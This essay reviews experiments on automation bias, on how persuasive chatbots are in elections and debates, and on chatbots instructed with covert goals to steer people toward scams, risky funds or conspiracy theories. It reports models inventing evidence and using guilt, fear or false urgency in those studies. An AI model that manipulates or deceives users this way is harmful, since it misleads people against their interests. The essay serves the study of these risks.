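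Yet doctors can still be misled by a chatbot's errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial run in Pakistan in summer 2025. All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers had deliberately inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of the participants in both groups consulted the chatbot.

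The doctors given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about 28 points. The training did not prevent this. It may have helped, but the trial could not show whether it did because it had no untrained doctors for comparison.

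It had no group without a chatbot either, so it shows that wrong advice is worse than right advice, but not that it is worse than no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a study that does make this second comparison. In a simulated diagnostic task, 223 healthcare professionals did significantly worse with incorrect AI recommendations than at baseline.

Doctors can also make too little use of good advice. In a 2024 trial of 50 doctors from family, internal and emergency medicine, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* found no significant benefit from having a language model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* gives the median scores as 76% with the model and 74% with conventional resources only. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors who did not have it. Doctors may have become readier to use chatbots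 since then, but the trial is a reminder that more scepticism is not always an improvement.

Pathologists seem to resist wrong suggestions fairly well. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Two weeks later the experts repeated the task with estimates from an AI image-analysis system. The average error of their untimed estimates fell slightly, from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7. In practice, it often matters whether the figure is above or below 25%, the threshold for one kind of DNA sequencing. In 38 of the 560 AI-aided assessments (7%), an expert moved from the right side of the threshold to the wrong side after seeing a wrong AI estimate. In 29 others, an expert moved from the wrong side to the right one after seeing a correct estimate.

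This 7% is not comparable with the 80% from the puzzle experiments, because it is a share of all assessments, including those where the AI was right, while the 80% covers only cases in which someone consulted the chatbot and it was wrong. Some of the 38 reversals may not be due to the AI, since people who estimate the same image twice sometimes give different answers. But the experts were clearly reluctant to change their verdicts. Time pressure did not make harmful reversals more frequent, though the estimates in those cases were further off, by an average of 28 points compared with 19 without time pressure.

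Much everyday work with AI consists of checking its output line by line. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) studied this with 2,784 online workers who read carbon dioxide emissions from tables in company reports. The workers had to decide whether suggested values, which they believed came from an AI, were right. Some also had to supply the correct value whenever they rejected a suggestion, and this extra effort made them more likely to accept wrong ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites the experiment as evidence that mental shortcuts contribute to automation bias. Employers who ask staff to fix each error they find may therefore make them less likely to report errors.

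Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than age or other demographic characteristics. Beck and colleagues had surveyed the same people a week earlier, and those who were sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall. Shaw and Nave similarly found that people who trusted AI more accepted wrong answers more often. Neither experiment changed anyone's attitude, so it is unclear whether making people more sceptical would make them more accurate.

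Specialists checking suggested labels in clinical notes did better in an earlier experiment. In *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* (2021), the median user accepted wrong labels only 17% of the time. But users with suggestions were worse at finding what the system had left out, marking a median of 58% of the passages for which it made no suggestion, compared with 74% for users working without suggestions. The puzzle experiments could not have detected these errors of omission because every question had one answer to get right or wrong.

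### Why a chatbot's mistakes are hard to see

The students in Skitka's flight simulation could see from their gauges when the aid was wrong, but a chatbot's user usually has nothing on the screen to check an answer against. Older software also tended to fail visibly, with an error message or a blank field, while a chatbot that lacks the answer can produce a paragraph that looks just like a correct one. In Study 3, Shaw and Nave asked people after each question how confident they were, and people were about as confident when the chatbot had been wrong as when it had been right.

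Fluent wording may make people more likely to follow a wrong answer by suggesting more certainty than the answer deserves. The claim is common and plausible, but *Augmentation or erosion?* found no direct test of it in the medical studies it reviewed. Testing it would require giving people the same wrong answer in fluent and halting versions.

An explanation should help people catch mistakes by giving them steps to check, but a language model can also write a plausible argument for a wrong answer, and its explanation may not describe how it reached that answer. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, studied what happens when people cannot easily check the answer. They gave high-school graduates eight problems from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam, each with an AI answer, and paid them for correctly judging whether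 the answer was right. Half of the answers were wrong.

People who saw only the answer accepted 61% of the correct answers and about 53% of the wrong ones, the latter calculated from the paper's figures. When the answer came with an explanation arguing for it, they accepted 75% of the correct ones and about 58% of the wrong ones. The explanation made people more likely to believe the AI whether it was right or wrong, though the effect was somewhat larger when it was right. An explanation that argued both for and against the answer worked better, and people accepted 68% of the correct answers and 47% of the wrong ones.

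The paper concludes that one-sided explanations increase "false trust", which it defines as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. But by that measure, people who saw no explanation did worst, at 47.3%, compared with 43.9% for those who saw the one-sided explanation. People who saw the one-sided explanation did accept more of the wrong answers, 58% compared with 53%. Each group had 25 people who judged four wrong answers each, so the difference is about five judgements and could easily be chance. The explanation had a larger effect on how many answers people accepted altogether.

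Palod and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and others with similar results. Explanations from language models made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers, but people relied less on incorrect answers when the model cited sources or its explanation contradicted itself. A reader who does not know the subject can still notice a contradiction, but has no such clue when a wrong answer comes with a coherent explanation.

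### When people do notice

People respond to a chatbot's errors when they can see them. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written request. Some saw one failure, others three or five. The participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a 50-cent reward if it drew the diagram correctly. The average bids were 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five. Whether the tool had failed on easy or hard diagrams made no significant difference.

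People bid less for the tool when they had seen it fail more often, but their bids fell too little. If the tool had kept succeeding at the rate they had just seen, the chance to use it would have been worth 45 cents after one failure, 35 after three and 25 after five. Bids fell by only 6 cents over that range, though the value fell by 20. People who had seen the tool work nine times out of ten also bid well below what it was worth. They may have doubted their own ability to write a good request, or disliked the risk, but these bids show no sign of blind faith in AI. The same person could still accept a wrong answer from a chatbot, because the experimenters had shown her each diagram beside the one it was supposed to match, and a chatbot user may have no correct answer to compare.

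## How persuasive are AI systems, and why?

The chatbots in those experiments gave an answer with a short explanation and left people to accept or reject it. A chatbot can also argue for a position, answer objections and keep producing reasons as long as someone keeps reading. Most of the research on how well this works concerns politics, where people usually already have an opinion and a chatbot can argue either side.

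### Measuring a change of mind

In a typical experiment, people rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, exchange written messages with a chatbot instructed to persuade them, and then rate the statement again. A randomly chosen control group has no such conversation or chats about something unrelated. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings, in percentage points.

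The control group matters because people often give a slightly different number when they answer the same question twice. If both groups start at an average of 40, and the persuaded group ends at 53 and the control group at 42, the effect is 11 points, not 13.

An average effect of 11 points could mean that everyone moved by 11 points, or that one person in five moved by 55. It isn't the percentage of people who changed sides, since someone who goes from 20 to 31 still disagrees with the statement, only less firmly. Changing a rating also has no consequences for participants, and some may give the answer they think the researchers want. Researchers therefore learn more by asking people for money, or by asking them again months later, than from a rating straight after the chat.

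### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

The largest experiment of this kind appeared in *Science* in December 2025. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues collected 76,977 responses from 42,357 people in Britain, who talked with 19 language models about 707 political issues. Participants could leave after two exchanges and still collect their fee, but the average conversation lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes. A version of GPT-4o from March 2025 moved people by 11.8 points, more than larger models did. A conversation with GPT-4o also moved people more than reading a 200-word message from it, by about 9 points compared with 6.1.

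Post-training, the further training that shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned from a large body of text, affected persuasiveness more than the model's size did. Models trained with ten times as much computing power were about 1.6 points more persuasive, but two versions of GPT-4o, probably of equal size, differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had post-trained them differently. The researchers also tried post-training of their own. They built a second model to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind, had the chatbot draft at least 12 replies at every turn, and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. On two open models, this added 2.3 points to a baseline of 7.3, and it made the smaller one, Llama 3.1 8B, at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

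Post-training raised persuasiveness by up to 51%, though the commercial models gained only about 0.6 points from the method. The small model's result is more worrying because many models of that size run on a laptop, where no company can enforce its rules.

The model's instructions also affected how persuasive it was. The researchers tried eight prompts, and the best one told the model to concentrate on facts and evidence. It shifted people's views by 10.6 points, 27% more than the 8.3 points for a prompt that simply told the model to be as persuasive as possible. Two methods with a good reputation among human campaigners did worse than that simple prompt: moral reframing, which recasts an argument in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which relies on sympathetic listening and personal stories.

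Personalisation had little effect. Giving the models information about a participant's views and background, or training them on such information, added only 0.4 points on average and never more than one. Many people have feared personalisation since the consultancy Cambridge Analytica became notorious for claiming that it could target voters individually.

The most persuasive settings were also less accurate. Across all conversations, 81% of the chatbots' claims were accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a chatbot with every setting at its most persuasive would shift people's views by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among people who were initially opposed. About 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% in the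 average condition.

The false claims may not be what persuaded people. A better reading of the evidence is that a model pushed to produce many facts starts to produce inaccurate ones. David Rand, who co-wrote the paper, told Science News for *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that lies are not more compelling than truth. The researchers tested this by instructing one model to use fabricated information, and it became no more persuasive. But the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so the test was unlikely to reveal a difference.

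### Voters in three countries

Opinions on policy may be easier to change than a choice between candidates. A companion study in Nature, which Rand also helped lead, tested chatbots during real election campaigns. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the researchers recruited 2,306 US citizens before the 2024 presidential election and randomly assigned each to a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. They ran similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. Participants knew the chatbot would try to persuade them.

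In the United States, the conversations raised support for the candidate the chatbot promoted by two or three points on a 100-point scale, and about a third of the effect remained a month later (Vargiu and Nai, 2025, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*). People who had opposed the candidate moved further. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards Harris after about six minutes. In Canada and Poland, opposition voters moved by up to ten points (The Star, 2025, *Studies*).

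The difference between countries may be due to how much people already knew. By late 2024 most Americans already knew a lot about Donald Trump. Massachusetts voters had probably thought less about legalising psychedelic drugs, and when the researchers tested a ballot proposal on that subject there, the effects reached double digits.

Talking about policies worked better than talking about a candidate's personality, and facts and evidence again worked better than most other tactics. In all three countries, the chatbots arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing against them, although all the chatbots had instructions to stick to the facts.

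Vargiu and Nai compare these results with a realistic estimate that political advertising shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. The comparison overstates the chatbots' advantage, because a point on a preference scale is not a percentage point of the vote. A closer comparison comes from Rand, who says in News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find* that about one participant in ten in Canada and Poland, and one in 25 in the United States, reported a change in voting intention.

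A fairer test puts adverts and chatbots in the same experiment. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, did this with two Claude models and found them no more persuasive than real campaign adverts. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested four newer models, available in August 2025, which did better. On whether illegal immigrants should pay the lower college fees charged to state residents, a conversation raised the share of supporters by 20.3 percentage points and an advert by 13.5. But the advert lasted a minute at most, while the chatbot typically wrote more than 600 words, so part of the chatbot's lead may come from the extra time.

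### AI against skilled persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI can be more persuasive than people who, unlike a campaign video, can reply. The study compared several leading models with human persuaders in 18,978 written conversations. Participants did not learn whether their partner was a person or a machine. The table shows the results for political attitudes.

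| Human persuaders | Their effect, against a control chat | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 lay people, chosen at random | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 of the best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 43 of the debaters, after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

All the human debaters had reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues themselves, were paid for about eight hours of preparation, and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The AI was still more persuasive. Among participants who were initially opposed, 48% ended up agreeing with the AI's position, compared with 24% to 34% for the different groups of humans. The best individual human score was 9.9 points, four points below the AI's average.

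For the coaching, the debaters spent eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and read what the AI would have written in their place. Their persuasiveness rose by one point, which could be due to chance. The table shows them trailing the AI in the same experiment by 4.1 points after the coaching. Measured the same way, they had trailed by 6.0 points before it, so the gap narrowed by about a third.

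An experiment with real money had a similar result. Eighteen canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for Save the Children for seven years competed with Claude Opus 4.6 to persuade people to give the charity some of a £1 bonus. Compared with an unrelated chat, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. The attitude results are therefore unlikely to be mere politeness to researchers, though giving up 20 pence of an unexpected pound is a much smaller decision than changing a vote or moving a pension.

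The written format also suited the AI. Canvassers usually meet people face to face, where manner and voice may count for more. The platform blocked copying and pasting and stopped the human persuaders from typing while they waited for a reply, so they could not use prepared text as a call-centre worker might. None of them knew the person they were talking to, and a doctor or an old friend might be much more persuasive than a champion debater.

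### The claim-density account

The AI replied in under a second with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. To test whether this explained the AI's lead, Hackenburg and colleagues slowed some of the AI persuaders to about 92 seconds per reply and cut their replies to about 55 words. The constrained AI was 4.2 points less persuasive than the unconstrained one and no longer led the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, plus or minus about 1.7). Participants were randomly assigned to a version, so the limits on speed and length must have caused the drop. Conversations with both versions lasted about 6.5 exchanges, so the drop was not due to people leaving earlier.

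Why should speed and length matter so much? The researchers' explanation is claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes in a conversation, whether or not they are true. The argument has four steps:

1. An AI that writes faster and at greater length can make more claims. The unconstrained AI made about 37 in each conversation and the constrained AI about 12.
2. Persuaders who made more claims changed more minds. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in average persuasive effect (an R² of 0.89). The calculation used a logarithmic scale, on which going from 10 claims to 20 counts for as much as going from 20 to 40.
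3. After adjustment for the number of claims, it made no significant difference whether the persuader was an AI or a human.
4. Participants noticed the loss of information most. They rated the constrained AI about 12 points lower for the strength of its arguments and for how much they had learned from it, but only six or seven points lower for making them feel understood and for being enjoyable to talk to.

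Each step has good evidence, but together they don't prove the conclusion. The R² of 0.89 comes from 13 averages, and averaging removes most of the differences between individuals, so it is little guide to how well a count of claims would predict persuasion in any single conversation. More importantly, nobody varied the number of claims alone. The constraint changed speed, length and the number of claims together, and people who receive long messages in quick succession may just have less opportunity to think of objections.

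The debaters' results are hard to explain by claim density alone. Coaching raised their claims by about 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, which implies a rise from roughly three to between four and five. The constrained AI made about 12 but was no more persuasive than they were. Good debaters apparently persuade more with each claim, or persuade partly in some other way.

The experiments in Science are some help here because the researchers assigned the prompts at random. The instruction to use facts raised both the number of claims and the persuasive effect. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation under this instruction, compared with fewer than 10 under others. But the same instruction made no overall difference to persuasion in the 2026 experiments by Chen and colleagues. Three of the four models in the August 2025 round became slightly more persuasive, while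 GPT-4.1's effect fell from 17.1 percentage points to 12.7. GPT-4.1 may have handled the instruction badly, but the result suggests that telling a chatbot to supply facts does not reliably make it more persuasive.

Even if the claims are what persuade people, they could do so in several ways. Each claim may add a little weight. A long list may be more likely to include the one claim that a particular person finds convincing. Or people may take the number of claims as a sign that the case is strong, without examining any of them. By the definitions used earlier, the first two would be close to rational persuasion if the claims were true, whereas the third is a mental shortcut that a manipulator could exploit. The existing data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

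### Listeners rarely notice what is false

After each conversation, participants rated whether their partner had "lied or made things up". These ratings were almost unrelated to the share of claims that were inaccurate, with a correlation of 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. People felt they had learned just as much from false claims as from true ones, and the two were about equally persuasive.

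Shaw and Nave found the same weakness when their participants were about as confident after a wrong answer from a chatbot as after a right one. The median conversation here lasted 14 minutes. Checking 37 claims in that time would allow 23 seconds for each, with no time left to read or reply, so most people will accept nearly all of them unchecked.

Strictly speaking, though, this is not automation bias, because the participants did not know whether they were talking to a machine. Knowing that they are talking to an AI does not seem to protect people. When Chen and colleagues had one chatbot introduce itself as an AI and another as a human, the two were equally persuasive. An AI can therefore persuade people even if they place no special trust in computers. Outside the laboratory, someone who already uses a chatbot to look up facts may be even less inclined to check what it says about politics.

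Some models in the 2026 experiments were more accurate than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate. If the audience cannot tell the more accurate models from the less accurate ones, the accuracy of what they hear depends on the people who train the model and write its instructions. The next section covers whether such a system can talk people into falsehoods or harmful choices.

### How long the effect lasts

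In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about political issues, Hackenburg and colleagues questioned the participants again, and 2,782 responded. Among those who responded, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. The researchers also gave participants in the donation experiment a new £1 about four and a half months after it. Those who had talked to the AI or to a canvasser did not give detectably more than the control group.

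Earlier researchers had followed up with people after only one or two months. In the Science experiments, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. In Chen and colleagues' 2025 experiment, support for the immigration policy had fallen from 13 points above the control group to about 5 after five weeks. A single conversation seems to lose more than half its effect in the first month and most of the rest within a year. This estimate is only approximate because it combines different experiments with different models.

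Some effect remains, which counts against the idea that participants were just humouring the researchers. A campaign in a close election would be interested in a shift of 1.9 points from one 14-minute chat if it could get millions of voters to have the chat in the week before they voted.

### Attention and cost

Simon's objection concerns that condition. He accepts that AI systems can persuade people, but considers this easy compared with getting their attention, which the experiments avoid having to do by paying people to take part. The Science paper acknowledges that long conversations full of information are the most persuasive but may also be the hardest to bring about in ordinary life.

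To measure how hard it is to get people to talk to a chatbot, Chen and colleagues advertised a chatbot conversation on Meta's platforms and offered $1 for taking part. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advert, 73 (fewer than 1%) wrote at least two messages. They then estimated the cost of persuading one voter by each method.

In their surveys, a chatbot and a campaign video each raised support for a policy by about 5 percentage points a month later, or one new supporter for every 20 people. A conversation cost $3.68 through an unpaid advert on Meta, $2.64 through the paid one, and $2.39 through Prolific, a research recruitment website. At 20 conversations per persuaded voter, the totals are $74, $53 and $48. Simon reports that the range in the published version of the paper is $48 to $75.

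People watch an advert before a YouTube clip far less attentively than one in a paid survey, so for the video, Chen and colleagues assumed that only 1% of the effect would carry over. This leaves one new supporter for every 2,000 views. At $50 per thousand views, each new supporter would cost $100.

The chatbot's estimated cost of $48 to $75 per voter is lower than the video's $100 only because the assumptions favour the chatbot. The researchers assumed that the video would keep 1% of its effect outside the survey, the lowest guess from the 12 experts they had consulted, and that the chatbot would keep 100%. The median expert guessed 14%, which would bring the cost of the video down to about $7 per voter. If the chatbot also kept only 14% of its effect, its cost would rise to between $340 and $530. It probably wouldn't lose that much, since people who reply to a chatbot are at least reading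 it. The newer models in the 2026 experiments, which were about one and a half times as persuasive as an advert, would cost less per voter than the chatbot in this estimate. But on any assumptions near the middle of the range, conventional advertising is cheaper.

The number of people a campaign could reach is also limited. Prolific has about 110,000 active users in the United States, and talking to all of them would win an estimated 5,500 supporters. Inviting 130 million Americans through Meta might win 57,000, if people kept accepting at the same rate. YouTube advertising doesn't require people to accept an invitation, and a month of it can put a video in front of about 42 million people. That would win about 21,000 supporters at the pessimistic figure of 1%, and nearly 300,000 at the median expert's 14%.

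### What everyday use might change

All of this concerns campaigns that have to buy attention, but a company that runs a popular chatbot already has it. Hundreds of millions of people start conversations with general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. If the operator had a hidden interest in an election, reaching one more voter would cost it almost nothing. The same would be true of anyone who secretly gained control of the system. The attention bottleneck therefore gives little reassurance in either case.

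Repetition might also offset the fading. Suppose that each conversation shifts someone's view by 10 points and a third of any shift survives for a month. With one conversation a month, the total shift would level off at 15 points just after each conversation and 5 just before the next. With one a week, and the same rate of fading, it would eventually exceed 40 points just after each conversation. The real totals would be lower, because later conversations would have less effect as people's views approached the end of the scale and the chatbot ran out of new arguments. Still, the calculation shows why results from a single conversation may be a poor guide to the effects of a system that people use every day.

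Nobody knows yet whether repeated conversations make chatbots more or less persuasive, and Hackenburg and colleagues list this among the questions for future research. Chen and colleagues expect chatbots to become more persuasive as people grow to trust them and feel attached to them. But familiarity could equally make people bored or suspicious, and in an election they would also hear from friends, newspapers and the other side, perhaps through a rival chatbot. An operator that slanted thousands of answers to benefit from repetition would also run a greater risk of exposure than one that slanted a few.

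## Can AI systems steer people against their own interests?

If a chatbot persuades someone to support a new tax, it is hard to tell whether that person is worse off. Experiments on political opinions therefore reveal little about whether AI systems can lead people into choices that are bad for them. To find out, researchers need to instruct a chatbot to push people toward the worse of two options or toward believing a false claim.

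### Choosing the worse option

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 adults three decisions each. About half chose products, such as a fitness tracker or a weight-loss medicine, for an imaginary shopper with a stated budget. The others chose how to respond to an emotional problem, such as a conflict with a close friend. The researchers designed one of the four options in each decision to be the best. In the shopping tasks, the other three were a probable scam, a product over budget, and a cheap product whose subscription fees would eventually exceed the budget. Participants rated the options out of ten before and after talking with a chatbot for at least ten turns.

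The chatbot was GPT-4o with one of three sets of hidden instructions. The neutral version was instructed to help the person. The manipulative version earned 100 points for steering the person to one particular bad option, 50 for either of the other bad options and none for the best one. The third version had the same scoring system and a list of eleven psychological tactics, including flattery, guilt and false urgency.

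In the shopping tasks, people moved to a harmful option in 61.4% of decisions with the manipulative chatbot, compared with 28.3% with the neutral one. For the emotional problems, the figures were 42.3% and 12.8%. (The paper's abstract gives 62.3% and 35.8% for shopping, but only the figures in its results add up to 100% with the other outcomes.)

These percentages include people who switched from one bad option to another, so they don't show how many ended up with a good choice. Adding up the relevant categories shows that in the shopping tasks, people ended up rating the best option highest in about 48% of decisions with the neutral chatbot and 15% with the manipulative one. For the emotional problems, the figures were 66% and 37%.

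Part of that gap is due to the neutral chatbot's good advice. In the shopping tasks, the average rating of the best option rose by 1.0 point after a neutral conversation and fell by 0.6 after a manipulative one. The manipulative chatbot had a larger effect on the option it was promoting, whose rating rose by 1.5 points. Much of the harm to these shoppers therefore came from missing the help a neutral chatbot would have given them.

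Sabour and colleagues conclude that people are more susceptible in financial decisions than in emotional ones, because harmful shifts were more common in the shopping tasks. But harmful shifts were also more common there with a neutral chatbot. Manipulation added 33 percentage points in the shopping tasks and just under 30 in the emotional ones, a much smaller gap than the one between the overall rates.

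Harmful shifts occurred in 59.6% of shopping decisions and 41.5% of emotional ones when the chatbot had the list of tactics, about the same as without it. Someone who wants to misuse a chatbot may therefore need no knowledge of psychology, only a goal to put in its instructions. Few participants suspected anything. In the shopping tasks, 13% of those whose chatbot lacked the list mentioned signs of a hidden motive, compared with 29% of those whose chatbot had it, a difference that could be due to chance. Most people in both groups described the chatbot as helpful.

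The participants in this experiment spent no money, though, and they were shopping for needs that were not their own. A person buying medicine for herself might examine an unknown product with no reviews more carefully.

### A larger test with small sums of money

Akbulut and colleagues ran experiments with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India, using Google's Gemini 3 Pro as the chatbot. They asked people to give up small amounts of money. In the finance experiments, people divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one. In the health experiments, they chose between two food supplements, one of which worked better but had a greater risk of side effects. In the public policy experiments, they considered a proposal such as a reform of farm subsidies.

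About a third of the participants talked to a chatbot that had a covert goal, such as promoting the risky fund, and instructions to use manipulative cues. Another third talked to one with the same kind of goal but no instruction to manipulate, which was told not to deceive anyone or invent information. The rest read cards that favoured one side, so the experiment compares a chatbot with something like a one-sided leaflet, not with impartial information.

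The table shows how many people switched to the side that the chatbot or the cards promoted, as a percentage of those who initially leaned the other way. The percentages are calculated from the paper's counts.

| | Chatbot told to manipulate | Chatbot with covert goal only | Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Public policy | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Health | 55% | 41% | 46% |

In finance and public policy, both chatbots changed more minds than the cards did, and the difference between the two chatbots was small enough to be chance. But in public policy, 30.3% of replies from the chatbot told to manipulate contained at least one of eight manipulative cues, such as an appeal to guilt or fear, compared with 8.8% from the chatbot that was not told to. If cues were spread independently across replies, even the lower rate would mean that 37% of conversations with five replies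 contained at least one.

More than three times as many cues did not change more minds, perhaps because it was mostly the arguments that persuaded people. Both chatbots could give reasons and answer objections, and experiments on claim density suggest that many apparent facts are persuasive without any guilt or fear. Akbulut and colleagues' measure of efficacy counts every change of mind, whatever caused it.

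Appeals to fear or guilt may also backfire. People were less likely to move towards the chatbot's position in conversations where it made such appeals, and more likely to where it maligned a group of people or cast doubt on sources such as the news. But these are correlations, and the chatbot may have used fear and guilt when people were already resisting.

Manipulative cues are also hard to count reliably. The researchers used another language model to count them. It matched experts' labels on 95% of clear examples, but agreed with human raters only 57% of the time on deliberately difficult ones. Such errors would make any relationship between cues and changes of mind harder to detect.

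The finding that propensity does not predict efficacy covers only the public policy conversations, because the researchers did not count cues in the others. In the health conversations, the chatbot instructed to manipulate changed more minds (55%) than the one without that instruction (41%).

### Why the health results were different

The chatbots did worst relative to the cards in health, possibly because Gemini's safeguards on medical topics made it stick closely to the information in its instructions. Participants rated the health chatbots as more repetitive, less knowledgeable and less helpful than the others.

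The cards were also more persuasive in health, where they showed reviews by ordinary users, than in finance, where they gave the views of analysts. Among people who already leaned towards the promoted side, the chatbot instructed to manipulate strengthened the preference of 59% in health and 49% in finance. The cards did so for 58% in health and only 17% in finance. This difference between the cards explains much of why the chatbot appeared to succeed in finance and fail in health, so the health result is not evidence that people are safe from manipulation about their health.

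### What invented products can show

The funds and supplements did not exist, and participants had to stay in the browser window, so they could not look anything up. This probably made them easier to influence than savers who can read reviews or call their pension scheme. But the experiment may also underestimate the danger, because participants had only one short conversation with an unfamiliar chatbot. The results are most relevant to people who know nothing about a product and have no other source of information, which may well be true of someone choosing an investment fund for the first time.

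Participants' decisions about money are more informative than their ratings, but the sums were small. In the finance experiments, British participants could keep an extra £1 or invest it in the strategy they had chosen. About 61% of those who had talked to a chatbot invested it, compared with 52% of those who had read cards. In the other two domains, the chatbots had no clear effect on whether people gave up part of a bonus to support a cause or try a supplement.

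Investing the £1 wasn't obviously a bad decision either. According to the instructions, the money would double if the strategy did well and halve if it did badly. If those outcomes were equally likely, £1 would become £1.25 on average. Neither of the two funds was clearly worse than the other. The experiment shows that a chatbot can affect what people do with a small sum, but not that it can make them act against their own interests. In Sabour's experiment, the options were clearly good or bad, but participants had nothing at stake.

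The effects also varied by country. Participants in India were more willing than those in Britain and the United States to sign petitions or give up money in the policy experiments, even though their existing views strengthened less. Results from one country may therefore be a poor guide to results in another.

### Talking people into conspiracy theories

A false belief harms anyone who wants to know the truth, even if they never act on it. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tests how easily a chatbot can instil false beliefs. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, such as the claim that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour. They rated from 0 to 100 how likely the theory was to be true, discussed it with a chatbot that argued either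 for or against it, and rated it again.

The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards. Belief rose by 13.6 points when the chatbot argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it, a gap too small to show that persuasion was easier in either direction. The second experiment used the standard GPT-4o, whose safeguards made little difference. It argued for the theory in 97% of the conversations where it was told to, and belief rose by 11.9 points.

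In the third experiment, the standard model was instructed to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The fourth used four leading models from early 2026 and allowed them to invent evidence. The table shows the results when each model was instructed to argue for the theory.

| Model | Change in belief | Claims that were false |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | 27% |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | 23% |
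| GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | 41% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | 82% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | 89% |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | 4% |

GPT-5.2 ignored its instructions in most conversations and argued against the theory, so belief in it fell. A developer can evidently build a capable model that resists this kind of misuse, but the results from the other three models show that developers had not generally done so. The percentages of false claims are approximate because another language model checked the claims.

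The accuracy instruction worked in two ways. In about 15% of conversations, the chatbot failed to argue for the conspiracy theory, often because setting out the facts led it to argue against the theory instead, and belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. When it did argue for the theory, it was about 64% as persuasive as the standard model without the instruction. The instruction did not significantly weaken the chatbot's arguments against conspiracy theories, which still lowered belief by 11 points.

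The instruction did not remove the influence altogether, because a chatbot can also mislead people with true statements, just as a person can by talking only about real plane crashes. Costello and colleagues call this "paltering". In the quarter of standard GPT-4o's conversations with the most accurate claims, belief in the theory still rose by 11.5 points. An operator who wants to mislead the public can also leave the instruction out.

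### Corrections, and what people pass on

After the conversation, the researchers told participants that the chatbot had misled them, and a second chatbot rebutted its false claims. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, leaving it 5.8 points below its level before the conversation. The false beliefs could therefore be reversed, at least within minutes of being formed. But the correction came immediately, covered exactly what the person had just heard, and included an admission that the chatbot had been trying to deceive them, whereas someone misled by a chatbot at home may never receive a correction.

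In the first experiment, the chatbot moved 16% of people by 40 points or more when it argued against the theory, but only 7% when it argued for it, which is also reassuring. It could easily convince people that a theory might have some truth to it, but it was less able to make them firm believers.

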